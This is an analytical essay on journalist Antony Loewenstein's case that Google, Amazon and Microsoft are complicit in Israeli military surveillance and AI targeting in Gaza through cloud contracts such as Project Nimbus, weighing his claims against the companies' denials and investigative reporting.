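# Antony Loewenstein on Google, Amazon and Microsoft's work for the Israeli state and military

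## Antony Loewenstein and the cloud contracts he criticises

Antony Loewenstein is an Australian and German investigative journalist, author and film-maker. His best-known book, *The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), is about Israel's exports of weapons and surveillance technology. Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, he has also criticised Google, Amazon and Microsoft. All three American companies sell cloud computing to Israeli state bodies, renting them storage, computing power and software in the companies' own data centres. Loewenstein argues that these sales, which include artificial intelligence, make the companies complicit in what the Israeli military does to Palestinians. But a Google spokesperson quoted by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, said that the company's main Israeli contract was "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads".

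The dispute continued in 2026. Israelnetz's *Google und Israel* (2026), a German news article from June, describes American graduates walking out of a speech by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, over the company's business with the Israeli government.

Much of Loewenstein's earlier work is about repression and people who profit from disaster. The *Bio* on his website lists *My Israel Question* (2006), *The Blogging Revolution* (2008), on the internet under repressive regimes, and *Disaster Capitalism* (2015). He lived in East Jerusalem between 2016 and 2020, and an essay he wrote for *The New York Review of Books* in 2019 partly prompted *The Palestine Laboratory*. He is open about his politics, having co-founded the advocacy group Independent Australian Jewish Voices and co-edited *After Zionism*, a collection arguing for a single state in Israel and Palestine. In *Q&A with Antony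 Loewenstein, author of The Palestine Laboratory* (2023), an interview with his publisher, Verso, he says that he grew up in a secular Jewish home where everyone expected him to support Israel, and that Israeli actions in the West Bank and Gaza disillusioned him. This background does not establish whether his factual claims are accurate. *The Palestine Laboratory* won the Walkley Book Award, a leading Australian journalism prize, in 2023.

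### The thesis of *The Palestine Laboratory*

Verso published the book in May 2023, less than five months before the Hamas attack of 7 October. It argues that Israel tests weapons and surveillance tools on the Palestinians under its occupation, then uses that record to sell them abroad. The process starts in the army, where recruits build tools to do their jobs. Veterans of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, then found companies that develop surveillance products. Once Israeli forces have used a product on Palestinians, its maker takes videos and photographs from Palestine to arms fairs around the world and advertises it as "battle-tested". Loewenstein calls this arrangement the Palestine laboratory and, in a passage quoted in Leiden University's *Book Review*, describes it as "a signature Israeli selling point". The state authorises the exports and benefits from them diplomatically.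 Loewenstein's best-known example is Pegasus, a phone-hacking tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group. He says Israeli governments have offered it to potential allies in the hope of winning, among other things, their votes at the United Nations.

Mairav Zonszein, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, found this persuasive, but argued in *Why Israel tests its spyware on Palestinians* (2023) that Loewenstein should have talked more to the people under surveillance. Meghar (2025), in *Book Review — The Palestine Laboratory*, praised the evidence but wanted an economic account of how shareholder pressure on arms companies helps to keep a conflict going. Her objection matters more for American cloud firms, because an account in which the Israeli state is the driving force does not explain why companies in California and Washington State would want its business.

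Loewenstein has since taken the argument to film and audio. Al Jazeera English broadcast a two-part film version, presented by Loewenstein and directed by Dan Davies, on 30 January and 6 February 2025. According to Al Jazeera's *‘The Palestine Laboratory’ exposes Israel’s export of unique systems of control* (2025), the first part follows him back to Israel during the Gaza war and covers Unit 8200, the arms makers' "tested" labels and the military's use of AI to choose targets. In the second, he follows the exports to Mexico and India and looks at Israel's secret arms trade with apartheid-era South Africa. He has also hosted a podcast since 29 November 2025. Pod Engine's directory page, *The Antony Loewenstein Podcast*, records 47 episodes up to 12 October 2026. The second episode is about AI and surveillance, and Loewenstein writes in his summary that Silicon Valley's days of designing tools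 to improve the world "are long gone".

### From Israel as seller to Israel as customer

The export thesis is about technology that flows out of Israel. American technology companies appear in it as social media platforms. In the Verso interview, Loewenstein accuses Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and others of working closely with Israel and of deleting or demoting critical posts. Meta and Twitter have the same role in Meghar's chapter-by-chapter summary of the book. Neither the interview nor the summary mentions a cloud contract.

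Loewenstein has criticised the cloud contracts in interviews during the Gaza war. In TimeTurk's *‘Project Nimbus key asset in Israel’s war on Gaza, occupied Palestine’*, he calls Project Nimbus, the contract under which Google and Amazon supply the Israeli government, "a key asset for Israel's military-industrial complex". Here Israel is buying technology rather than selling it, and the suppliers are among the largest companies in the world. He has also appeared alongside Ariel Koren, a former Google employee who campaigned against the contract.

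The two arguments fit together if cloud computing is one of the laboratory's supplies. A military that watches millions of people collects more recordings, images and files than it can easily store or search, and rented computers help with both. On that reading, Google and Amazon supply the laboratory, whose customers include the governments that buy Israeli spyware. The cloud companies could play this role without exporting anything from Israel or advertising what the military does with their servers.

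The extension needs a different sort of evidence. For the export thesis, Loewenstein could use the sellers' own marketing, since an arms company wants its buyers to know where its drone has flown. Cloud companies have little reason to advertise their military work. According to Biddle (2024), in *Israel’s leading arms makers required to use Google & Amazon cloud services*, Google "routinely downplays the military elements" of its Israeli contract and Amazon says little at all. It is also harder to infer how a cloud service is used from the product itself, because a rented server can do almost anything, whereas a surveillance drone has a fairly narrow range of uses.

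### What a cloud provider sells

A cloud provider owns large buildings full of computers and rents out their capacity. The simplest product is storage, which customers rent by the gigabyte and can expand at short notice. Customers can also rent computing power by the hour, running programs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that behave like physical ones. A ministry that needs a thousand machines for one week a year can rent them for that week instead of buying them.

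Providers also sell finished software, which includes most of their AI services. A customer's program can send a sentence in Arabic and get back a Hebrew translation, or send a photograph and get back a list of the objects in it. To match faces, the service reduces each face to a string of numbers, compares it with those stored from earlier photographs, and returns the closest matches with a score for how similar they are. Amazon's face-matching service is called Rekognition. Customers with more specific needs can rent tools to build models from their own data.

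*Google and Amazon*, an essay critical of both companies, cites press reports that Google supplies Israel with large-scale storage, image and video analysis, and tools for developing AI models. The essay calls these capabilities "well suited for surveillance and military applications", which is fair, though they also have many other uses.

A tax office and an intelligence archive buy much the same things: disks, processors, a search index and models that recognise patterns. The tax office uses them on millions of files about named people, to read scanned forms, match records that belong to the same person and find returns that look odd. Intelligence analysts use them on recordings, photographs and messages, to transcribe speech, translate the text, link a voice or face to a name and pick out anyone who looks suspicious. The data differ, and so does what officials do with the results, since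 a wrong match at the tax office means an unpleasant letter but in a war could get someone killed.

Cloud providers measure how much each customer stores and computes so they can bill for it, but the content belongs to the customer, and providers normally undertake not to read it. A list of the services a government has bought therefore shows what it could have done with them, but is weak evidence of what it did. Anyone who wants to accuse a company or clear it needs internal documents, technical records, or a person who worked on the system.

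The commercial services are also distinct from the systems the Israeli military reportedly uses to recommend targets. One of these, Lavender, reportedly marks people as suspected militants, including junior ones, whom the military may then attack. Another, The Gospel, recommends buildings. According to Common Dreams, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on Lavender but could not confirm whether civilian firms, including cloud companies, had helped develop it.

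### Project Nimbus

Israel's finance ministry runs Project Nimbus through its Government Procurement Administration. Work on it began in early 2019, according to IUCC, a body that arranges cloud services for Israeli academic research. On 21 April 2021 the ministry announced that Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had won the tender. The government said on 24 May that it had signed the deal. In *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*, Scheer (2021) described the deal as providing cloud services for "the country's public sector and military".

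According to Responsible Statecraft, the stated goal of Nimbus was to get ministries to move their information systems onto the winning bidders' servers and buy advanced services from those companies. NDTV lists four phases: acquiring and building the infrastructure, writing a government policy for moving to the cloud, carrying out the move, and then controlling and optimising the result. *Migrating the state into corporate clouds*, a peer-reviewed article, describes Nimbus as a plan to move "the entire Israeli state" into six new or repurposed corporate data centres.

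Those data centres are in Israel, and the finance ministry said this would keep information within the country's borders under strict security rules. Google opened its Tel Aviv "region", a local group of data centres, in 2022, and AWS planned to open its own in the first half of 2023. Daniels (2021), in *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services*, wrote that Google's region would serve private companies as well as the government, "just like any other Google Cloud region".

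Daniels, a Google vice president, also said that the contract runs for an initial seven years and that the Israeli government may extend it to as many as 23 in total. Counting from 2021, the first period ends in about 2028 and the last possible extension ends in about 2044.

Nearly every account values the Nimbus deal at $1.2 billion, but sources differ on what that figure measures. The Times of Israel's *Amazon Web Services to open data centers in Israel in 2023* gives 4 billion shekels, or $1.23 billion, as the size of the deal. NDTV gives the same 4 billion shekels as the initial investment in the local sites, and Globes' *Amazon and Google win Israel's Nimbus cloud tender* gives it as the estimated cost of setting them up. The figure may therefore describe construction more than payments to Google and Amazon. Either way, it covers the whole government, so it doesn't show how much the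 military spends.

The military's place among the customers is better documented. Daniels says Google would help with healthcare, transport and education. He does not mention the armed forces, but says the agreement covers "all government entities from across the state". Israeli finance ministry officials, however, included the military from the first day, and Globes reported that the Israel Defense Forces would move from local computers to the cloud along with the ministries. Three years later Biddle described both the Israel Defense Forces and the Ministry of Defense as Nimbus customers. Many civilian bodies also use the framework. Universities buy research computing through it at a discount, and a Google Cloud press release announces the Rabbinical Court as a customer.

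Microsoft bid for the Nimbus contract and lost, as did Oracle and IBM. Orbach (2021), in *Amazon's AWS and Google big winners*, reported that Microsoft and Oracle had gone to court in the preceding week to try to delay the announcement. Microsoft sells its Azure cloud platform to Israeli bodies under separate agreements. When Loewenstein criticises Google, Amazon and Microsoft together, he is therefore talking about at least two sets of contracts. A leaked document about the military's use of Azure would not prove anything about how it uses Nimbus.

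## Loewenstein's case against Google, Amazon and Microsoft

Loewenstein has made his case against the three companies mostly in brief remarks in interviews. He gave one of the fuller versions to the American journalist Chris Hedges in November 2025. He said Israel had spent years collecting information on Palestinians in Gaza, partly by interrogating people who applied for permission to leave. He said that after 7 October 2023 Israel was "desperate for new targets" and fed the information into an AI system, with support from the cloud services of Amazon, Google and others. By his account, the system showed a possible target to a person, who took perhaps 15 to 20 seconds to approve or reject it. He added that there had never been an open investigation into how the system works.

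Loewenstein claims that Israel's AI targeting depended on the three companies, that they knew what they were assisting, that they wanted something other than money, that they are legally liable, and that they already share the state's aims. He is more sure of some of these claims than others, and evidence that would settle one is often irrelevant to another.

### Dependence

"Israel could not survive this system without Silicon Valley help," Loewenstein told Hedges, presumably meaning that the system would not survive without it. He said this was because of the volume of data. Israel wanted to keep information about everyone in Gaza, and companies including Microsoft and the American data-analysis firm Palantir provided "massive cloud space" for it.

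He was less sure in Jewish Currents' *Debating the “Palestine Laboratory”* (2025), a podcast debate published on 4 December. He called the companies' cloud services "essential", but said it was "hard to say" whether Israel could have managed without them, since "it existed before October 7". He refers to November 2025 as the current month in both conversations, so he probably hadn't changed his mind between them. The weaker version of his claim is that the companies let Israel do much more of something it was already doing.

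Paul Biggar, the founder of the campaign group Tech for Palestine, goes further than Loewenstein. In *The Genocide Could Not Have Been Done Without Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Zeteo, 2026), he claims that the three companies and Palantir were indispensable to the genocide as a whole. Loewenstein also calls the war a genocide, but he told Hedges only that the targeting system needed them.

The difference matters because Loewenstein's own sources in Israel told him that the aim of the bombing was mass destruction, not precision. Rhys Machold, who teaches international relations at the University of Glasgow and opposed Loewenstein in the Jewish Currents debate, sees carpet bombing in the pictures from Gaza and thinks the outcome is the same with or without AI. He also suspects that the Israeli state would rather have people talk about AI than about genocide. If he is right about the outcome,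 the military could have flattened much of Gaza with crude bombs and very little rented computing. The moderator, Arielle Angel, helped Loewenstein's case by suggesting that the point of the AI was to generate as many targets as possible. On that view the cloud added speed and quantity, which is still a smaller claim than "could not survive".

Israelis have also disagreed about the dependence. The Israel Democracy Institute's op-ed *Flying Out of Microsoft's Cloud* says the three companies hold "the keys to Israel's sovereignty". But a military official quoted in Scoop's *Violating The Terms Of Service* said that losing some of Microsoft's services had not damaged the military's operations.

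### Knowledge

Loewenstein made the second claim to Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, in April 2024, in the week that Google dismissed 28 employees over sit-ins in New York and California. In the text that TimeTurk carried, he said, "Both Google and Amazon are knowingly assisting Israeli actions." He did not mention Microsoft, and in the remarks that Anadolu printed he cited no document or witness showing what managers at Google or Amazon knew.

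He came closer to giving a reason in early 2025, in an article for Middle East Eye. Countercurrents' *Probes Reveal Depth of Big Tech Complicity in Israel’s AI-Driven Gaza Slaughter* (2025) quotes him as writing that "corporate behemoths" were storing massive amounts of information about Palestinian life, and that its use in a time of war and mass surveillance was "obvious". He wrote that Israel was building a database on every Palestinian under occupation, including "what they want, what they fear, and what they post online". His argument is that anyone, including the companies, could foresee how a military at war would use such an archive without opening the files.

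Foreseeability supports only part of Loewenstein's accusation. Google and Amazon knew that the military was a customer, since Israeli officials had announced it in 2021. That doesn't establish that they knew officers were using their servers to decide whom to bomb, and "assisting Israeli actions" could refer to either. In the same interview, he called it only "highly likely" that Israel was using Project Nimbus in its AI-enabled warfare. It would be odd for him to accuse the companies of knowing about a use he was still inferring, unless he thought they knew more than he did, which is possible.

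### Motive

"The money for them wasn't that huge," Loewenstein told Hedges, because Israel is a small country. He thinks the companies used their work for Israel as "a model to show what massive cloud services can do" in mass killing and targeting. He expects other governments to want the same system and to ask Israel for advice on it, and he thinks this is why the companies were so keen to provide the service. In the Jewish Currents debate he went further, saying that the companies were themselves "using Gaza as a laboratory".

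The first half of the claim is easy to check for Google and Amazon. Project Nimbus is usually valued at $1.2 billion over an initial seven years, or about $171 million a year for the two companies together. AWS had sales of about $90 billion in 2023 and about $129 billion in 2025, according to Amazon's annual results. Even if Amazon received all the Nimbus money, the contract would have been worth 0.19% of AWS's sales in 2023 and 0.13% in 2025.

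Loewenstein is right that the money is small for companies of this size. Given the doubt about what the $1.2 billion measures, the true figure could be a good deal higher. But even at ten times the usual estimate, Nimbus would bring in $1.7 billion a year, or 1.3% of AWS's 2025 sales. Microsoft's Azure contracts would need a separate calculation.

It is less clear what follows from that. A company that accepts modest revenue and years of protest by its own staff might expect its reward elsewhere. The description of Loewenstein's July 2025 podcast appearance, Middle East Eye's *Silicon Valley, Israel and the new AI arms race*, refers to Microsoft and Amazon competing for defence contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. Revenue of $171 million a year is small by comparison, and the work could serve as a demonstration to help win those larger contracts.

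Yet a cloud company reaches $129 billion in sales by adding up a very large number of customers, most of them worth a fraction of a percent of the total. Google and Amazon also had commercial reasons to want this contract, including its possible length and the private customers that new data centres in Israel could attract. Their rivals wanted it too. Oracle hired Uzi Moscovitch to lobby against the award, according to Poulson. Moscovitch had commanded the Israeli military's Computer Services Directorate from 2011 to 2016. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also described Nimbus in commercial terms, telling Bloomberg in an interview quoted by KQED that it was a request for proposal from the finance ministry. That description suits Google, but companies did compete for the contract.

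Timing is also a problem for this argument. Israel chose the winning bidders two and a half years before the war, so the companies cannot have bid in order to show what the cloud could do in Gaza after 7 October. That motive could explain what they agreed to afterwards. Time magazine reported in April 2024, according to TimeTurk, that Google had negotiated a deeper partnership with Israel's defence ministry during the war. But suppliers routinely sell more to existing customers, so the deal need not reflect such a motive.

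The low revenue is therefore as consistent with ordinary competition as with a showcase. A sales presentation in which one of the companies cites Gaza to another military would help distinguish the two, as would an internal message giving the chance to do so as a reason to take the work. Loewenstein presents the motive as his own reading, with "I think" and "I would argue". The nearest thing to a public showcase came from the customer, the Israeli military. At a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024, the head of its central computing unit, Col. Racheli Dembinsky, showed slides with the logos of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure to about 100 people from the military and industry, Responsible Statecraft reported. Google plays down its military work in public, which fits poorly with using it as a showcase, although its salespeople may be more open with generals in private.

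Machold agreed with Loewenstein about the companies' interest in Gaza but gave a different reason, saying they were "harvesting enormous amounts of data" from the war. That claim would need separate evidence, because such companies usually promise to limit how they use customers' data.

### Liability and alignment

The legal claim also comes from the Hedges interview. "Those companies to me are legally liable," Loewenstein said. "No question about that in their direct involvement and complicity in genocide." He presented this as his opinion with "to me", then largely dropped that qualification with "No question". He did not name a court or a statute. In 2024 he had told Anadolu that Silicon Valley "must be held accountable for its role", a demand people can make on moral grounds regardless of the law.

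The alignment claim is the most recent of the five and the hardest to attribute to Loewenstein in his own words. He appeared on the technology podcast Computer Says Maybe in June 2026. The producers wrote in their summary that Israel and the United States do not need to take control of their domestic technology industries because the industries are "already so ideologically aligned with their regimes". Read strictly, this pairs each state with its own industry, so Google, Amazon and Microsoft would be aligned with Israel only through Washington. He had been more direct in the Jewish Currents debate, where he said that Silicon Valley "very much admires what Israel's doing" and is investing heavily in the country's technology sector. The subject had also come up in his Middle East Eye appearance. Its chapter headings, as listed in Neuer Weg's *How Palantir, Google & Amazon armed Israel's genocide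 in Gaza* (2025), include an "ideological shift in silicon valley" and the breaking up of big technology companies.

Palantir fits this description better than the three cloud companies do. *How Silicon Valley became central to Israel's war on Palestinians* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, calls Palantir "unapologetic" in its support for Israel and notes that in January 2024 it agreed a partnership with the defence ministry for "war-related missions". Google, by contrast, presents its contract as civilian, and Microsoft suspended some of its services to the Israeli military in 2025. Companies that wholeheartedly shared the military's aims would not be expected to do this, though they might if they were worried about their reputation.

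Loewenstein's claim that the companies are ideologically aligned with Israel also fits awkwardly with his claim that they want a showcase to win contracts with other militaries, because either motive could explain the work without the other. Executives can have both motives, but each claim needs its own evidence.

### From "highly likely" to "no question"

Loewenstein sounded much more certain in November 2025 than he had in April 2024. In 2024 he called it "highly likely" that Israel was using Nimbus in its AI warfare, but by November 2025 he was stating as fact that Amazon and Google supported the targeting system. He also went from demanding accountability to saying there was "no question" that the companies are legally liable. He had already said without hedging in 2024 that they acted "knowingly".

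In her July 2024 lecture, Dembinsky confirmed publicly for the first time that the military was using cloud storage and AI services from civilian technology companies in the Gaza war. The Associated Press found in February 2025 that Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology had "skyrocketed" after the Hamas attack, as Common Dreams reported. This was partly because the war had strained the military's own servers and made it rely more on outside suppliers, according to the extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, an organisation that tracks allegations against companies. In May Microsoft confirmed that it sold cloud and AI services to the defence ministry, but denied that anyone had used its tools to harm civilians in Gaza. After these disclosures, Loewenstein no longer had to infer that the military was using commercial clouds during the war.

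Asser Institute's *[Interview] Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* (2025) summarises documents obtained by The Intercept, an American news site, which indicated that Google knew it would not be able to fully monitor what Israel did with Nimbus. In August 2025, journalists reported that Unit 8200 was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in late 2021. On 29 October, shortly before the Hedges interview, *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) described the "stringent & unorthodox controls" that Google and Amazon had accepted in the Nimbus contract.

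These reports justified more confidence about the facts, though more for some companies than for others. The most detailed account of how Israeli intelligence used a cloud service was about Microsoft, which Loewenstein had left out in April 2024. When he described the targeting system to Hedges, he named Amazon and Google first.

None of the reports settled the legal question either. The closest was a letter in which Human Rights Watch (2025), Amnesty International and other groups urged Microsoft to suspend business that they said was contributing to "grave human rights abuses and international crimes". The letter shows that organisations with legal expertise share Loewenstein's concern and consider it serious, but it is an allegation rather than a ruling, so it does not support the certainty of "no question".

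He made all five claims before The Guardian reported on Amazon's face matching in November 2026. The military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. It had also told the company about the use, according to Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon για να παρακολουθεί* (2026). If these reports are right, the photographs may already have been on Amazon's servers when he told Anadolu that Amazon was "knowingly assisting". The reports are much closer to the sort of evidence his claim about knowledge had lacked, although matching faces is not the same as choosing targets.

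### The argument step by step

Loewenstein does not set his case out as a formal argument. Put together from his interviews, it runs roughly as follows.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| 1. The Israeli military uses mass surveillance and AI to choose whom and what to attack in Gaza. | Factual |
| 2. Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply cloud services on which this work relies. | Factual |
| 3. The companies know this, or it is too obvious for them to miss. | Factual |
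| 4. What Israel has done in Gaza is genocide. | Legal, applied to disputed facts |
| 5. A company that knowingly helps to commit genocide is complicit in it and liable. | Legal |
| 6. The companies are therefore legally liable. | Legal conclusion, from 1 to 5 |
| 7. Anyone who knowingly helps to kill civilians on a mass scale must answer for it, whether or not a court can act. | Moral |
| 8. Silicon Valley must therefore answer for its role. | Moral conclusion, from 1, 2, 3 and 7 |

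The table leaves out Loewenstein's claims about motive and alignment because neither conclusion depends on them. A company that sold the same storage for an ordinary profit, without trying to impress other militaries, would have given the military the same help. The two claims explain why the companies took the work and why Loewenstein doubts that they will give it up voluntarily.

He does not need the strong form of the dependence claim either. Someone who lends a getaway car has helped with the robbery even if the robbers could have found another car, so "hard to say" weakens Loewenstein's case less than it might seem to. His moral conclusion also does not depend on step 4. A reader who thinks genocide is the wrong word for the war could still accept that the companies helped to kill civilians and should be held accountable.

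The argument depends much more on steps 2 and 3, which have to hold for each company separately. Loewenstein tends to name the companies together, but a document showing what Microsoft stored for Unit 8200 doesn't establish either step for Google. Step 3 also doesn't distinguish between knowing that the military uses a service to choose targets and being able to guess that it does, and "knowingly" in step 5 may not apply equally to both.

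## The companies' defence and the evidence on military use

The three companies answer the accusation differently. Google describes the purpose of its contract. In TIME's *Google Contract Shows Deal With Israel Defense Ministry*, a Google spokesperson says that Project Nimbus serves ministries "such as finance, healthcare, transportation, and education". The company's denial about sensitive or classified military workloads (programs or tasks that a customer runs on rented computers) refers to those "relevant to weapons or intelligence services".

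In its defence, Microsoft relies on an investigation of itself. In a statement of 15 May 2025, Microsoft (2025) said that its staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents, and had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken the terms of service. It added that militaries typically run surveillance and operations on their own software or on products from defence suppliers, and that it had provided Israel with nothing of that kind.

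Amazon has said the least. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims*, an AWS spokesperson told The Guardian in November 2026 that the company had no "visibility" into customers' workloads. The spokesperson also said AWS does not discuss customers without their consent.

The argument that a provider cannot see what its customers do is serious, because hospitals and banks would not rent servers from a company whose staff read their files. Some of the companies' critics accept the argument's factual claim. Google employees told TIME that the company has little ability to monitor customers, especially governments. Gabriel Schubiner, a former Google employee who organises with No Tech for Apartheid, the campaign against Nimbus, makes a similar point in Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone'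 in Gaza*.

But the same argument weakens the denials, because Microsoft cannot rule out harm if it cannot see how the Israeli military uses its software. Microsoft partly conceded this in May 2025, when it said that its reviews did not cover software running on customers' own machines or the Israeli government cloud that other companies supply.

### Google and the defence ministry, April 2024

Time magazine obtained a draft contract dated 27 March 2024, under which Google would charge Israel's defence ministry more than $1 million for consulting. The ministry already had a "landing zone", a secure entry point through which it could store data, process it and use AI services, and wanted to open it to "multiple units". Time's copy was unsigned, but a Google employee had commented that the parties would sign offline because it was "an Israel/Nimbus deal".

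This is evidence that the ministry could store and process data on Google's cloud. The draft did not specify any military application, and Time found no evidence that the military used Google's cloud for targeting.

Google's account still looks incomplete. The spokesperson's list of ministries, which Time published on 8 April, left out defence. When Time asked about the contract two days later, Google declined to comment further. In a description quoted by KQED, Israel's finance ministry says it leads Nimbus with the defence ministry, the military and other bodies. Google's denial could be literally true, since work "directed at" civilian ministries can also be useful to soldiers, but most readers would take it as a broader assurance than that.

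The military also used a Google product that needed no government contract. Citing The New York Times, The Intercept (2024) reported that a face-recognition programme in Gaza relied on software from the Israeli company Corsight and on Google Photos, a consumer app for organising pictures. The military was using these tools for analysis, and the programme led to wrongful detentions, according to Hürriyet Daily News. This case also fits the companies' defence best, because Google had not sold the military a special product.

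### Intelligence files on Amazon's servers, August 2024

In August 2024, +972 and Local Call published the first detailed account of intelligence work done on a commercial cloud. They had a recording of Dembinsky's lecture, and they spoke to seven intelligence officials and to people in the defence ministry, the arms industry and the cloud companies. Responsible Statecraft republished the investigation.

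Three security sources said the Military Intelligence Directorate kept one of its data systems on AWS and had used it for mass surveillance in Gaza since at least the end of 2022. Intelligence sources said the military needed outside storage mainly for billions of audio files. One user described making "orders from Amazon" while working at two screens, one connected to AWS and the other to the army's private systems.

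The investigation also links the archive to air strikes. Three people who had taken part in attacks said officers sometimes used the AWS system for "supplementary information" before striking suspected militants, and that some of these strikes killed many civilians. Another source had used it to find out who was in a large building where the army had located a senior Hamas member among hundreds of refugees and sick people. Commanders called off that attack, partly because they did not know where he was in the building and partly because they feared for Israel's image.

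The same defence sources, however, called the material on AWS "negligible" in operational use compared with what the military kept on its own systems. The journalists could not confirm that the military had bought this storage through Nimbus. Any link between the cloud companies and Lavender also remained unconfirmed.

The army told them that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the public ones. This does not quite contradict the sources, because a surveillance archive could have been on AWS without ever being on the internal cloud. Speaking under his own name, Anatoly Kushnir, whose company Comm-IT was helping military units move to the cloud, similarly said that "the operational side is definitely not there", but that the military kept some intelligence on civilian clouds.

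### Microsoft and Google, early 2025

In January 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call published an investigation based partly on leaked Microsoft documents. +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* lists units that used Azure. They include Ofek, the air force unit that manages the "target bank", a set of large databases of potential targets for lethal strikes. A unit involved in targeting therefore used Microsoft's services, but it could have bought them for many purposes. Arab News' *Microsoft’s ties to IDF deepened during Gaza war, investigation reveals* (2025) summarises the findings more strongly, saying that an air force unit used Microsoft services to develop databases of potential targets.

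The Associated Press published its own investigation in February. Fortune (2025), which carried it, called Israel's recent wars a leading instance of American commercial AI models being used in active warfare. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) later summarised the agency's findings in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. The military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, which it could then cross-check with its own AI targeting systems. This is analysis, one step away from choosing a target. The military's use of commercial AI rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack, although it may have started from a very low level.

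In the same period, The Washington Post reported on Google, using documents about the defence ministry's requests for AI. A Google cloud employee had pushed the ministry's requests forward, according to The Jerusalem Post. Ynetnews' *This is how Google changed the battlefield in Gaza* says the ministry wanted Vertex, a Google platform for analysing data and running AI models adapted to a customer's needs. The ministry warned that it would turn to Amazon if Google was too slow. It also wanted an AI assistant that could process documents and audio files, which Ynetnews presumes was for operations. The documents show Google helping the ministry get tools for analysis but do not connect those tools to a strike.

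### The archive of intercepted calls, August 2025

Less than three months after Microsoft's "no evidence" statement, The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 kept an archive of phone calls on Azure. They relied on leaked documents and on sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence. The unit had collected the calls across Gaza and the West Bank, mostly from people not suspected of anything. Members of the unit told the journalists that officers had used the archive to prepare air strikes. The investigation documents the storage of the calls better than their analysis or the link to strikes.

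Microsoft responded on 15 August by hiring the law firm Covington & Burling to examine what it called "additional and precise allegations". It said its standard terms prohibit storing calls obtained through broad or mass surveillance of civilians. WBUR's *Microsoft revokes IDF's access to technology it used to store surveillance data* (2025) reports that the company had withdrawn the military's access to the technology in question by late September.

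The May review missed an archive of this size, so it is weak evidence that there was nothing else to find. Microsoft had interviewed dozens of employees and found no breach of its terms, while an intelligence unit was reportedly using its servers in a way those terms forbid. Biesecker and colleagues had already noted that Microsoft would not say whether it or the outside firm had consulted the Israeli military, and that it had not published the firm's report.

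### Weapons makers, October 2025

In October 2025 The Intercept reported that Amazon had sold cloud services to Israeli weapons makers. The site's 2024 article *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* had already shown that the arrangement was partly compulsory.

The sales are weak evidence about the storage of intelligence or the choice of targets, since an arms company also keeps payrolls and spare-parts lists. They are more relevant to Google's claim that its Nimbus work has nothing to do with weapons, and the purchasing requirement covered Google as well as Amazon.

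### Amazon's face matching, November 2026

On 16 November 2026 The Guardian published an investigation by Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham into the military's use of Rekognition. The department that uploaded the 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv is called Rolling Stone, after the database it runs. According to *Guardian* (2026), an article on the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, the database holds identity photographs, family ties, work permits and checkpoint crossings for millions of people.

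Soldiers in Gaza had also been photographing displaced people at checkpoints, and the military compared those pictures with its databases to identify people and flag suspected militants. Davies and Abraham could not establish whether the checkpoint pictures were among the 3.5 million.

It is less clear what the military did with Rekognition. The Jerusalem Post says the military reportedly used it early in the war to identify hostages and terrorism suspects. Truzman (2026), who writes for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, reads The Guardian's article differently. *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* says that the article connects Rekognition only to the hostages, and that its passage on suspects refers to "facial recognition technology" in general. BriefTea's *Israel Uploaded 3.5m Photos Of Palestinians To Amazon Face-Scanning Tool*, a short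 summary of a Haaretz report, says it is unclear whether the system ever became operational.

Truzman is also right to separate Rekognition from the mistakes in Gaza that The Guardian cites, which came from the programme using Corsight and Google Photos. Amazon advises public-safety users of Rekognition to require a similarity score of at least 99 percent and have a person check the result. It is not known whether the military followed this advice. So the investigation shows storage, an intention to analyse, and some analysis in the search for hostages, but no link to strikes.

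ynet's *יוצרי הסרט נז"א* (2026), an Israeli news article, points out that The Guardian did not reproduce the documents. Both reporters had also worked on *NAZA*, a Guardian-backed documentary about the killing of Palestinian civilians, and the article promotes it. Those are reasons for some caution. But AWS did not deny the upload in its published reply, although it did deny another allegation, that soldiers had worked from its Tel Aviv offices. The military declined to comment.

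### Could the military have managed without the companies?

Israeli officers provide the best support for Loewenstein's claim that Israel's system could not survive without Silicon Valley. Dembinsky's unit ran an "operational cloud" on the military's own servers, with applications for marking bombing targets and watching drone footage. She called it a "weapons platform". When the ground invasion began in late October 2023, so many new users joined that the cloud overloaded. The unit switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but still ran short and decided to "go outside, to the civilian world". She said the companies' AI was even more important than their storage.

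Col. Avi Dadon, who headed the defence ministry's purchasing administration until 2023, told +972 and Local Call that killing a particular person requires analysts to keep "billions of details" that look uninteresting until they suddenly need them. He said the military would have to keep deleting these details if it stored them on its own servers. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, wrote in 2021 that Israel had so much secret intelligence that it could store it "only in companies such as Amazon, Google, or Microsoft".

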